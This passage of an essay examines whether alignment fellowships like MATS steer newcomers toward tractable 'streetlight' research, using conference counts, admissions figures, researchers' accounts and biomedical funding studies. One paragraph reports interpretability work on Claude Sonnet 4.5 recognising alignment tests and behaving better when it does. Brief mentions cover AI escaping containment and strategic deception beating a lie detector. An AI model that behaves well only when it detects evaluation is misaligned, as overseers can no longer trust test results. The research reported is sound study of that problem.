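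Wentworth replied that he worries less about the amount of poor work in alignment than about the poor work getting the most attention. If so, a measure of the field should track influence, including which papers people cite, which get their authors hired, and which newcomers try to extend. But the other researcher recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, and that almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, when it came out. A count weighted by attention would have scored that research low at the time.

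Some arguments depend more on the absolute number of researchers than on their share of the field. Soares, for example, would like to see two hundred people on the hard part. The 2025 headcount has 134 people in agent foundations, interpretability and the Alignment Research Center combined. The table undercounts, but Soares would also reject most of the 134, so his complaint holds under almost any choice of categories. It also holds however fast the rest of the field grows, because people who join to do red-teaming lower the share working on the hard problems without reducing the number.

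None of this shows why people work on the problems they do. Suppose 1,000 newcomers enter the field and 200 of them are drawn to hard problems. A few years later, only 5% of the people still in the field work on hard problems. Training may have changed the tastes of 150 people. Those 150 may instead have learned that their chances of success were worse than they thought and sensibly switched, or they may be waiting for a grant that would let them go back. It is also possible that nobody changed and 158 of the 200 left while everyone else stayed, since 42 out of 842 is also about 5%. A snapshot of the field would look the same in every case, so it should not change how likely anyone thinks a habit is compared with the other explanations.

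In the conference data, the number of agent foundations papers barely changed, with six in 2020, eight in 2025 and an average of just under six a year in between. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Interpretability grew from 19 papers to 417 but also lost share, because work on attacking, testing and constraining models grew faster, from 18% of the total to 60%.

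Judging by conference papers, then, established theorists did not leave agent foundations in large numbers, but newcomers worked on other subjects. If the 2025 papers had been split as the 2020 papers were, 226 of them would have been on agent foundations. However, the 2020 share is based on only six papers, so it is a poor guide to what newcomers would have done without training programmes, and many of them might never have entered the field.

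The timing doesn't identify a cause either. Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Silva connects the change in subjects with the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something new to attack and constrain. But MATS started in late 2021 and its early cohorts were publishing in the same years, so a habit formed in training would produce much the same curve. Better evidence would come from tracking a programme that changed how it chose its projects. If training shapes the field, the work of that programme's later alumni should shift a year or two after the change, while the work of people who entered by other routes in the same years should not.

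Such a series needs categories that stay the same. The shallow reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the reviewers searched more thoroughly each time. The reviewers also replaced their main division of the field between the last two editions, and according to their *Methodology* the current categories are specific to this year. The headcount table gives one staff figure per organisation, so it can show organisations opening and closing but not a team changing its subject. The conference data provide the best series of the three because they use the same definitions for all six years.

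The most useful data would track individual researchers, recording the year each entered the field, how they trained, and which problems they worked on, in order. Changes in the number of people working on hard problems could then be separated into arrivals, departures and switches between problems. The data would also allow comparisons among researchers who entered in the same year through a short fellowship, a doctorate or independent study. If all three groups were distributed across problems in the same way, the claim that fellowships are steering the field would be hard to defend. If the fellows' distribution differed, the claim would gain some support, although fellowships may attract people who already like quick experiments.

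A rough first version of this measurement would take little work. MATS reports how many of its alumni stay in the field. That number doesn't show which problems they work on, but MATS has also produced more than 220 papers. Someone could classify these papers with Silva's definitions and compare them with papers by other newcomers from the same years. Mentors chose many of the MATS projects, however, so the comparison should also cover the first project each author chose after leaving the program.

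## Weighing what researchers say about their own choices

Counts of papers can show which problems newcomers choose, but not why. Many alignment researchers have explained their choices in public, and how much weight an explanation deserves depends on what its author could know. Researchers know what they were thinking when they changed direction, though they may misremember it. They also know what their colleagues worked on and what those colleagues said about it. But nobody can observe why hundreds of other people avoid hard problems, so any explanation of that is a theory, however many of those people the researcher has met.

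### Wentworth's model of flinching

Wentworth thinks selection explains most of the pattern, but in *The Field of AI Alignment* he also models how one researcher thinks. Carol, an invented newcomer, takes an interest in ELK and reads until she notices that someone could tamper with the sensors. She wonders briefly whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, which Wentworth counts as her first thought about the real problem. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start, and she reflexively turns back to something easier.

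Carol looks for reasons only after that. She may add an assumption that removes the difficulty and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is still useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard part. Wentworth thinks she most often gives no reason, because the people around her treat the work as useful and she never asks whether it brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence. He doesn't think the particular reason matters, because if someone argues her out of one, she will find another. He thinks she needs a foothold on the problem instead.

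This is a flinch because of the order of events. If Carol first judged that she had little chance of solving the harder problem and then chose the easier one, she would be weighing each problem's value against her odds of solving it, and she might be right. She would also give the same reasons as someone who had flinched.

Wentworth's evidence comes from his conversations with researchers and a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in one attempt. Apparently the participants very reliably invented a false assumption and declared the level impossible without it. This is useful because a puzzle level has a known solution, so the organiser can tell that the assumption was false, which nobody can do for ELK. But if people do this with any hard puzzle, the flinch is a general human tendency and not something a fellowship taught them. Carol also flinches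 without having been through a programme. On this model, training could at most reward her for flinching.

One later reviewer of the post dismissed it as "armchair psychologizing" about people who disagree with its author, though another found the flinching model insightful. The more serious version of the complaint is that the model can be used to explain away any answer Carol gives. A bad reason counts as rationalising, a good reason counts as rationalising well, and giving no reason counts as the most common case.

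Wentworth admits that he is being unfair. He apologises to the researchers he describes, tells them they aren't his audience, and refers them to other posts by himself and Soares for the arguments against their plans. This is a reasonable way to keep a post short, but his case then depends on those arguments. His model is meant to explain why the field is avoiding the hard part, and the other posts have to show that it is. If they fail, Carol had good reasons for her choice and there is no flinch to explain. The model therefore can't be used as further evidence that the work is misdirected.

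Anyone can tell this kind of story about why other researchers choose their work. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth cites as an example of people who don't flinch. He replied with a parody in which a physicist named John writes a postmortem on the whole field to excuse his own programme's lack of empirical grounding. The parody has about as much evidence behind it as the story of Carol.

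One commenter said that if Wentworth's model were right, Wentworth should be able to convince the commenter's friends that research agendas they like are doomed. The commenter was fairly sure he couldn't. A flinch might protect Carol's own project, but it's less clear why it would protect a project she merely admires. Wentworth could answer that her friends' approval explains this, but then approval, rather than the flinch, would explain most of the pattern.

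Another commenter, defending the model, suggested that a flinch distorts a person's other beliefs. For example, someone may be attached to the idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a sealed environment. When others convince him that a very capable AI could talk its way out, he quietly stops believing that AI will become that capable. He then fails to see the flaws in a different plan, such as releasing AI systems in stages and recalling any that misbehave. This can be tested, because a researcher who flinches should make mistakes about factual questions that bear on her plan, and they should mostly favour it, while one who has simply misjudged the odds should err in both directions.

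A third commenter asked whether the flinch happens at all, since pointing out a new difficulty usually wins people respect in alignment. Someone replied that it does, recalling that five years earlier people would more or less admit that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would look for something fundable. If the memory is accurate, it is evidence of an incentive effect on people who, unlike Carol, knew what they were doing and why.

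A commenter who shared much of Wentworth's frustration had a more mundane explanation. They thought most misdirected researchers had never asked what it would take to make superintelligent AI go well, and they had met extremely smart people who hadn't. The difference matters a good deal to someone running a training programme, because an organiser can put the question to people who have never considered it, but asking it would not remove a habit.

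### The argument about whether MATS leaves a mark

The exchange most relevant to the claim about training began when a physics PhD student asked in the comments how to start contributing to alignment. The student's only lead was to apply to MATS, which "sounds like a great way to end up doing streetlight research".

One commenter advised the student to go anyway, because even if the project turned out to be useless, the student would learn about other research directions and could argue with people about which problems mattered. The commenter added that "you can stop doing the streetlight stuff afterwards if you want to".

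Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment theorist, disagreed. He thought MATS would push the student towards streetlighting unless the student had a special ability to resist. He expected it to use up the student's motivation, energy and hope, and to surround the student with people whose expectations would push the same way, both during the programme and afterwards. With $30,000 a year and no programme, he said, the student could start thinking about alignment from scratch, whereas after MATS the student would be applying for the extension, writing a proposal to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for this kind of work, and wondering whether to go into probes, evaluations or red-teaming.

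Someone at MATS, apparently Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, defended the programme in a reply, calling good mentorship and criticism from peers incredibly valuable for new researchers. But the writer conceded to Benson-Tilsen that fellows ideally shouldn't feel pushed to write highly competitive grant applications so early, and that some should be able to explore for a year or two without a six-month deadline. The writer added that something of the kind was in preparation. MATS has since opened a Residency, but it doesn't admit the newcomers the reply was about.

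Nobody in this exchange reported having changed. The first commenter's advice applies only "if you want to", and critics of the training doubt that a fellow would still want to. Benson-Tilsen's account combines two kinds of effect. A loss of motivation and hope would change the student and might last, but the student's choices could recover once the pressure from grant applications and colleagues' expectations ended. In its reply, MATS conceded only the funding pressure. Both sides therefore agree that incentives have an effect but disagree about whether the programme does anything more, and neither offered evidence on that question.

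### Researchers who describe their own change

Some junior researchers in the same discussion gave first-hand accounts. One wrote that the mindset of putting their head down to "get something done" had burned them out that year. They didn't recommend MATS to everyone, because some people do better with slow work.

Another replied that almost all junior researchers face incentives to "paper grind" for longer than they should. The writer thought one good paper is worth having because it shows funders and employers that its author can do safety research. But the writer had given up the paper-grinding mindset over the previous six months and was much happier. The writer would have given it up sooner if not for short-term grants, which require visible progress, and added that hard problems need a depth of understanding that problems one can finish during MATS might not.

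This is about as close as anyone comes to describing their own streetlight habit. The writer kept the preference after it had stopped being useful, then noticed and dropped it. But the writer blames the delay on grants, which would make it an incentive effect. If some of it was habit, the habit went away within months, at least in one person who was looking for it. Fellows whose preference never went away would have no such change to report.

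A participant in the second MATS cohort described finishing the programme with the belief that language models were only simulators, which imitated the text they had learned from and had no goals of their own. This seemed to imply that people could safely build superhuman research assistants from them with a little extra training, and the researcher said so in a talk to people learning about alignment. The researcher later decided that this was wrong, because a system that can do original research must choose its actions for the sake of their results.

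The mistaken belief, if it was one, made tractable work look better than it was. The researcher blamed the "ambient memes of the time" and trying too hard to learn from the best current technology, not MATS in particular. Another researcher replied that the old view had probably been closer to the truth. In either case, the first researcher's estimate changed and then changed back on reflection, whereas a habit would be harder to change by argument.

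Tan (2024) gives a much fuller account in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, often by finding a *circuit*, a small set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. Tan had been very optimistic about sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of features, each ideally standing for one concept. He built a tool for them at a hackathon and then worked on them in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream, but the results were middling. He also looked for the circuits a small model uses to refuse harmful requests, and found little of interest.

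After six months he moved to what he calls prosaic interpretability, which starts from experiments on how models behave and doesn't assume a theory of how networks represent things. One reason was importance. He wants to know what a model's goals and beliefs are, and he thought interpretability researchers were spending too much effort on showing that their methods were valid. He also thought the new approach often gets results faster. Finally, he had been making slow progress, which he attributes partly to poor mentorship opportunities, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but mainly to not enjoying the work.

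Wentworth criticises prosaic alignment but largely exempts interpretability, so on his view Tan's move from interpretability to prosaic alignment took him to a worse area with quicker feedback. Tan thinks he left a method that wasn't answering his question for one that might. Both descriptions fit, and Tan's own account can't settle whether his move was an example of the streetlight effect, because that depends on how far the old method could have gone.

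Tan says he was leaving interpretability just as it was becoming more popular, and that this made him feel very conflicted, so he wasn't following fashion within that field. He had spent a training phase on sparse autoencoders and then gave them up, so his taste for that kind of project didn't last, though a more general taste for quick experiments could have. He was also about to start another MATS placement, with Owain Evans, whose experiments he cites as a model for the new approach. An observer therefore can't tell how much of his change of direction was due to the change of mentor.

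### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

About a year after Tan, his former mentor's team described a similar change. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda, Conmy and six others published in late 2025, announced that the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those that suited its skills.

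The team's account of its own mistakes is the most revealing part. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how closely the reconstructed activations matched the originals' effect on the model for a given number of active features. Scores on this measure kept improving, but nobody knew how useful an improvement was. The team learned far more by trying the method on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. The features were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

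The ambitious project was the one with the misleading metric. Its aim was as hard as any in the field, but from month to month the researchers were improving that metric because they could. By the team's own account, this was rather like streetlighting. That is a good reason not to judge a researcher's habits by her research area.

The team now starts with a goal that would really help, then picks a *proxy task* that it can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The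 best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the effort the field had put into them.

The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. This is nearly the same as asking whether a simplified problem keeps the difficulty of the original. As an example of failure, the team describes a lie detector that catches only models that write out their intention to lie. It would score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

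As the Google DeepMind team says, its move was towards both more important work and easier feedback. The team argues that research with feedback makes faster progress per unit of effort even if very capable AI is 20 years away. It also takes seriously the chance that such AI will arrive within two to five years, so it particularly values work that could be useful by then. When the best available proxy tasks are extremely limited, it usually recommends waiting until models improve enough to make better ones possible.

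A critic should press hardest on that recommendation. Some problems may not get a good proxy task until models are capable enough to be dangerous, and a team that waits for one will start work on those problems late. Soares would presumably say this about the sharp left turn. A team that waits is betting that better evidence will arrive before the problem becomes urgent.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and earlier argued to Wentworth that a few people doing good work can be enough, took the other side. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he says that the ambitious programme is still making progress towards understanding networks fully, despite rumours that it is dead. He accepts that less ambitious approaches have more immediate value, but argues that understanding a mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on.

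The ambitious side also has quick results. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) presented a method that Gao's team had developed for training models whose circuits people can follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the work as "a very ambitious bet". The researchers found small circuits that were enough to produce simple behaviours. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Gao how the method would scale, since the circuits behind a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The work may take years to reach its larger goal, but Gao's team already had results to report.

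*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who take the pragmatic approach should decide whether they are trying to understand the model or to improve a metric, and say which. It discusses tools that answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. These tools may be useful, but one might say that the model was reasoning about being tested when the activations contain nothing of the kind. The Google DeepMind team would probably answer that a good proxy task can measure understanding, as when researchers try to find a goal that others have hidden in a model.

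Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs work on the pragmatic approach. That would be a quarter to a half of the headcount's 122 interpretability FTEs, but the two estimates come from different people and cover different sets of organisations.

Neither side attributes its choice to its training. Researchers with similar skills saw much the same results within the same few years, but drew opposite conclusions about how to spend their time. They cite disagreements about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how much anyone can learn without a practical test. These are disagreements about value and odds, as one would expect if the choices were based mostly on judgment. Skills matter too, and the Google DeepMind team says it picks problems that suit its skills. This looks a little like skill lock-in, though the team was willing to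 cut back its work on a method it had invested in heavily.

Its members are experienced researchers, so their account is weak evidence about what a first project does to a newcomer. It matters more for the projects that newcomers will get, because Nanda and Conmy both supervise MATS fellows and the team uses the document to ask other researchers to adopt its approach. A fellow who leaves their streams with a strong preference for fast feedback may have picked it up by habit, or may have been persuaded by the argument for it.

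### Polls, and what people cannot report

All of these people chose to write. A survey could also reach researchers who didn't, but the polls that bear on the question are informal. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen compares the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts and mentions a poll he ran during the eighth about Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book. A "significant minority" seemed to have preordered it, which he takes as a fairly good sign that someone is engaging seriously with the risk of AI causing human extinction. He gives neither the number of respondents nor the exact question. Even with both, the poll would measure interest in an argument rather than choice of research problem, since a fellow can order the book and still spend the summer training probes, for good reasons or bad ones.

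Votes on comments are also a kind of poll. One reader of the argument about MATS was surprised by how many people endorsed a comment on the programme and streetlighting, and concluded that more people shared the criticism than they had thought. But the voters were reading a post that accused the field of streetlighting, so they are hardly representative, and many may never have taken part in MATS.

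Wording would be a problem even in a careful survey. Former fellows who are asked whether the programme gave them a taste for easy problems are being asked to admit a fault, and most will say no whether or not it is true. It would be better to ask what they would work on with two years of guaranteed money and no need to publish. If many name a harder problem than their present one, incentives are holding them back. But a sincere answer naming another quick project could come from either a streetlight habit or a correct judgment of the odds.

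Denials therefore tell an organiser very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks a given researcher has a 30% chance of having the habit, and he tells her that he chose his problem for its importance. If 90% of researchers with the habit would say this, and 95% of those without it, her estimate drops only to about 29%. An admission is more informative. If 10% of those with the habit would admit to it, and 5% of those without it would wrongly accuse themselves, an admission raises her estimate to about 46%. This is a reason to take more notice of the junior researcher who dropped the paper grind than of the many who say nothing. For the same reason, the Google DeepMind team's criticism of its own work on sparse autoencoders deserves some weight, although the team used it to argue for its new approach.

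People who have left the field are mostly missing from these accounts. Suppose 100 MATS alumni receive a survey, only the 75 still in the field answer, and 15 of them say the programme made them prefer quick results. That is 20% of the answers, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, depending on how the other 25 would have answered. Some of them may have left because they made no progress on a hard problem they loved, and others because they were tired of quick projects.

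People also tend to remember neater reasons for a choice once they know how it turned out. Tan published his reasons on 30 December 2024, before he began the new placement, so he couldn't have adjusted them to fit its results. The researcher from the second MATS cohort had once defended the old belief in front of an audience, which makes it harder to misremember. For most fellows, the closest equivalents are their applications and midway research plans, which record what they wanted to work on before anyone knew how the project would end.

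## Separating a trained habit from selection, incentives and skills

Selection, incentives and skill lock-in can each make a programme's alumni look as if they have a streetlight habit, and an organiser would need a different remedy for each. Choosing different training projects might prevent a habit, but it would not change the terms of the grants alumni apply for afterwards.

### What would tell the four explanations apart

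Selection can change which problems a group works on without changing any person in it. Detecting this requires following everyone who started, including those who left. If the people who stayed still work on the kind of problem they wanted at the start, but the group's mix of problems has shifted, then departures explain the shift.

An incentive effect ends when the incentives change. A researcher funded by six-month grants may train probes because each renewal requires a result. If she then gets a five-year grant and turns to ELK, the short grants were holding her back. The new funding has to last long enough, though. If she gets one free year before she faces employers who count papers, she still has good reason to spend it on papers.

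Skill lock-in weakens as retraining gets easier. A researcher who has spent three years on probes might need six weeks to write a good probe paper and two years to contribute anything to agent foundations. She would be right to consider that difference in her odds of success when choosing what to work on. If someone funds a year of mathematics for her and she then changes fields, a lack of skills was the obstacle. AI agents are now making it easier for theorists to start running experiments, but they probably help experimenters less in becoming theorists. So they could draw people towards quick experiments without giving anyone a habit.

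A researcher with a streetlight habit would keep choosing quick problems even with free choice, secure funding and adequate skills. So would one who already preferred them before applying for training, or who accurately believed the hard problem was hopeless. The preference for quick work that remains when money and skills are no obstacle is therefore an upper limit on the strength of the habit.

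Suppose 80% of a programme's alumni choose quick projects on short grants. That share falls to 60% with five years of funding, and to 50% if they also get paid retraining. If 45% of similar people who never did a fellowship choose quick projects with the same funding and skills, the fellowship accounts for about 5 of the original 80 percentage points. Some of those 5 may reflect better judgment of a project's odds of success rather than habit.

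| Explanation | What changes | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Who stays | The mix shifts, but the people who stay want what they wanted at the start |
| Incentive effect | The terms of funding, publication or hiring | Choices move when funding becomes long and secure |
| Skill lock-in | What a person can do well | Choices move after cheap or paid retraining |
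| Streetlight habit | What a person prefers | Choices stay put after both, and similar people without the training choose differently |

One pressure can also cause several effects in turn. Suppose a funder turns down a researcher's second grant for ELK. If she leaves the field, that is selection. If she switches to probes to get the money, that is an incentive effect. After three years of probes, she may have few other skills and may have come to like the work. Funding for ELK would have kept her on it at the start, but might not bring her back three years later.

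### How selection can tilt a field by itself

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth illustrates selection with two invented newcomers who join a programme such as MATS straight after an ordinary computer science degree. Alice spends a few months on ELK, and Bob spends them on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue opposite sides of a question. Alice comes to understand much better why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and a sense of progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is producing something, but not whether it matters for safety.

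Wentworth thinks Bob's work is useless, but the model doesn't depend on that. He points out that selection would favour easy problems whether or not they were the right ones to work on.

He gives no figures, so these are invented. Fifty people start on hard problems and fifty on tractable ones. Each round of funding keeps 20% of the first group and 60% of the second.

| | On hard problems | On tractable problems | Tractable share |
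|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 18 | 90% |

If 100 people start evenly split between tractable and hard problems, and each round 60% of the first group and 20% of the second stay, the ratio of tractable to hard work triples every round without anyone's preferences changing. Retention rates of 90% and 30% would give the same shares but leave more people. After the first round, 40 people remain and 75% of them work on tractable problems. The share would also reach 75% if nobody left and 25 of the 50 people on hard problems switched to tractable ones, but then all 100 people would remain, so a list of names would distinguish the two cases.

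The tilt is smaller when new people keep arriving. If 100 newcomers join every round, half on each kind of problem, the field settles at about 125 people on tractable problems and 63 on hard ones, so 67% work on tractable problems. Among people who have lasted two rounds, the share is still 90%. Selection should therefore make the tractable share rise with seniority, whereas a habit formed in a first project should show as soon as that project ends.

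These numbers also suggest that selection among people already in the field can't explain all of the imbalance. If agent foundations, at 1.3% of the 2025 headcount, were the only hard work, then at these rates only about 2.6% of newcomers would start on it, so most of the imbalance would already exist when people arrive.

Wentworth describes a second kind of selection, which acts on theories. In his hypothetical example, the head of an AI company wants to win the race to general AI and also needs a safety strategy. He talks to two prominent thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's view can, with some stretching, be read as allowing a race. He adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through his company is even friendlier to racing. A researcher looking for a job would experience this as an incentive, because the company's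 official theory determines which safety jobs exist. Wentworth explains how this could happen but doesn't offer evidence that it did.

### Who gets into MATS

*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives unusually detailed figures for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. It is part of an unsigned website that appears to be the fellowship's own evaluation of its admissions, although the site isn't on MATS's domain. The tables are more useful than the written conclusions, which sometimes contradict them.

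MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers. Applicants could tick several research tracks, and they ticked empirical on 1,683 applications (76%) and theory on 687 (31%). Of the people who got offers, 107 (85%) had ticked empirical and 36 (29%) had ticked theory, so at least 17 had ticked both and at most 19 had ticked theory but not empirical.

The applicant pool was already skewed toward experiments, and admission skewed it only slightly further. Most applicants seem to arrive with a preference for experiments, which is evidence against fellowships creating most of it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people know what MATS offers. Someone set on theory may not apply, and someone who mildly prefers it may select both theory and experiments to improve their chances. The tracks are also only a rough guide to streetlighting.

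In the last stage, where each mentor's stream reviews its own applicants, streams ranked 33% of those who had ticked theory and 23% of those who had ticked empirical. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants got offers, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical ones. One likely reason is that theory streams had fewer places, though the overlap between tracks makes this hard to confirm. If so, some people who wanted to do theory and had impressed a mentor were turned away for lack of places, which is a selection effect that happens before any training.

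The scoring of applicants matters too. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, on the same unsigned site, a language model scored applicants on the empirical track. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counted for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%, so mathematics made up 7% of the total score. The roughly 600 highest scorers went on to the last stage.

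MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the streams she had chosen. An applicant with perfect marks on every scale would then score 80 out of 100. A physics postdoc, the kind of recruit Wentworth wants, could easily lose points this way. An empirical programme can reasonably look for people who can already do empirical work, and a few physicists with a score of 80 might still have got through. But a rule like this tends to admit people whose skills already fit the available projects. If they are still doing similar projects three years later, the fellowship did not necessarily teach them to prefer that work.

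The formula may even have favoured quick execution more than mentors do. When the evaluators worked out which parts of the score best predicted mentors' rankings, machine-learning engineering got no weight. Mentors in interpretability cared most about mathematics and relevant research experience. The overall score also had a correlation of only about 0.05 with results on a take-home test designed by Anthropic. Only 87 people took the test, and most weak applicants had already dropped out, so a modest relation is still possible.

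Wentworth blames recruitment, but a reviewer of his post replied that he is wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* partly supports the reviewer. The share of applicants with a master's or doctoral background rose from 52% in the sixth cohort to 64% in the ninth. For the tenth, the published categories add up to only 75% of applicants, so the apparent drop in doctoral applicants, from 28% to 8%, is probably a gap in the data. These figures cover applicants rather than fellows, and a master's degree in computer science isn't what Wentworth means by the level of a physics postdoc. Still, if lack of background is the main cause, a field that recruits more people with advanced training each year should see less avoidance of hard problems.

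### What happens to fellows afterwards

Most fellows stay in the field. In a call for applications, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, also puts the share at about 80%. Its compiler treats this as a rough indication, and the profiles include current participants, who haven't had a chance to leave. Over 10% of the people profiled did another fellowship after their first.

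A retention rate of 80% limits how much departures can explain. Suppose a cohort of 100 people starts out evenly split between tractable and hard problems, and all 20 who leave had been working on hard ones. The tractable share then rises from 50% to 62.5%, since 50 of the remaining 80 people work on tractable problems. Departures could raise the share by at most that much, and in practice they would raise it less, because some of the people who leave will have been doing tractable work such as training probes. The invented example above reached 75% in one round only because 60 of the 100 people left.

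But Alice would count as a success in these figures, because she left ELK for technical governance and still works in AI safety. She also left because she had learned something true about her chances, so even Wentworth's example of selection is partly a change of belief.

In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni, and 123 of them replied. They chose to take part, so the sample probably leans towards people who did well. The summary on the same unsigned site lists what they credited MATS with:

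| What respondents credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

None of the named answers is about wanting to work on different problems, so the survey could hardly have detected a streetlight habit. The answers fit the rival explanations better. Fellows gain skill at the kind of research they did in the programme, which may later make it harder to switch to other kinds. They also gain a reference, connections and a better résumé, which probably help them most with employers who value that kind of research. But respondents didn't report which problems they had given up or why, and gaining a skill doesn't show that it keeps them from switching.

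The survey's data on jobs are harder to use. In the most recent group of respondents, 94% are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at one of the leading AI companies. Few people hold two such jobs at once, so at least one label must mean something other than a current employer. These columns therefore can't show whether MATS sends everyone to the companies.

### What employers ask for

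An incentive effect exists only if someone rewards tractable work. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out what employers want, updating a report from May 2024. The result is a summary of impressions, and the interviewer, John Teichman, does not present it as a quantitative study, but it is still the most direct account of what fellows face when they look for work.

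The report distinguishes *Iterators*, who run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, from *Connectors*, who create new agendas, and *Amplifiers*, who help other people's research along by managing projects and explaining results. Technical organisations currently strongly prefer Iterators. MATS adds that producing people who can set agendas may be worth more to the field than adding people to existing ones. A fellow who responds sensibly to the job market may therefore do less good than she could, even if nothing is wrong with her research taste.

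The structure of organisations may explain part of this demand. In a discussion of the report, someone who had worked on it said that most organisations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. So most jobs might be for Iterators even in a field that chose its agendas perfectly. Being an Iterator also doesn't necessarily mean streetlighting. An Iterator could spend years running experiments for Gao's attempt to understand networks fully, and a Connector could found an agenda on an easy problem.

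Employers also seem to want more than quick results. The report describes research taste, the ability to identify promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. But some interviewees thought a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Senior staff are scarce, so organisations try hard to avoid hiring mistakes and rely heavily on the word of colleagues they trust. A fellow can show in three months that she executes well, and her mentor can vouch for it, but she would need much longer to show that she chose a hard problem wisely.

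A prediction in the same report would help test for an incentive effect. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily experimental work. If employers start paying for new agendas and former fellows quickly begin to propose them, their earlier preference for established ones was mostly a response to the market. If they try and fail, they probably lack the skills. If they can do it but would still rather not, a habit becomes more plausible. The prediction may be wrong. The same respondent said that no one had formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up, but that it seemed right about the direction.

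The MATS figures therefore show a lopsided group of applicants, a scoring rule that favours people with suitable skills, and employers who mostly want experiments run. Each of these could plausibly fill the field with tractable work even without a trained habit. But the figures don't rule out a habit, because nobody has published what individual fellows wanted before and after the programme, or separated fellows on long, secure funding from the rest.

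### What scientists do with long, forgiving funding

Biomedical research offers better evidence on incentives, because two large funders treat similar scientists very differently. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds people for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, mostly funds projects. Its grants have short review cycles and deliverables that the scientist sets out in advance, and those who fail struggle to get renewed.

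*Incentives and Creativity* (2011) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar achievements. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI group, and looked at how each group's work changed after the HHMI appointments. The appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. The topics of their papers shifted too, in ways that suggest they had started new lines of research.

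Most of these established scientists had built their careers under the usual rules. If early training had fixed their taste for safe projects, better terms should have made little difference. At least some of their caution seems to have come from incentives.

The main weakness is that HHMI chooses its investigators. Its reviewers may be good at spotting people who are about to do something bold, and matching on past achievements can't fully correct for this. The extra failures are weak evidence that HHMI didn't merely pick better scientists, who should have fewer bad papers. People who take more risks should have more of both good and bad papers. However, the reviewers might have picked risk-takers.

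The study also can't rule out a remaining habit. Citations and new topics are only loose proxies for working on harder and more valuable problems, and nobody knows how far these scientists would have moved if they had chosen problems purely by value and odds of success. All of them were highly successful, and a newcomer with one published paper on probes may respond differently to five years of freedom and may have fewer ideas about how to use it.

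### Why biologists keep studying the same genes

Genetics has a problem much like the one critics describe in alignment. By 1991, scientists had reported on 16% of human protein-coding genes. Those genes still accounted for 49% of the literature published in 2015.

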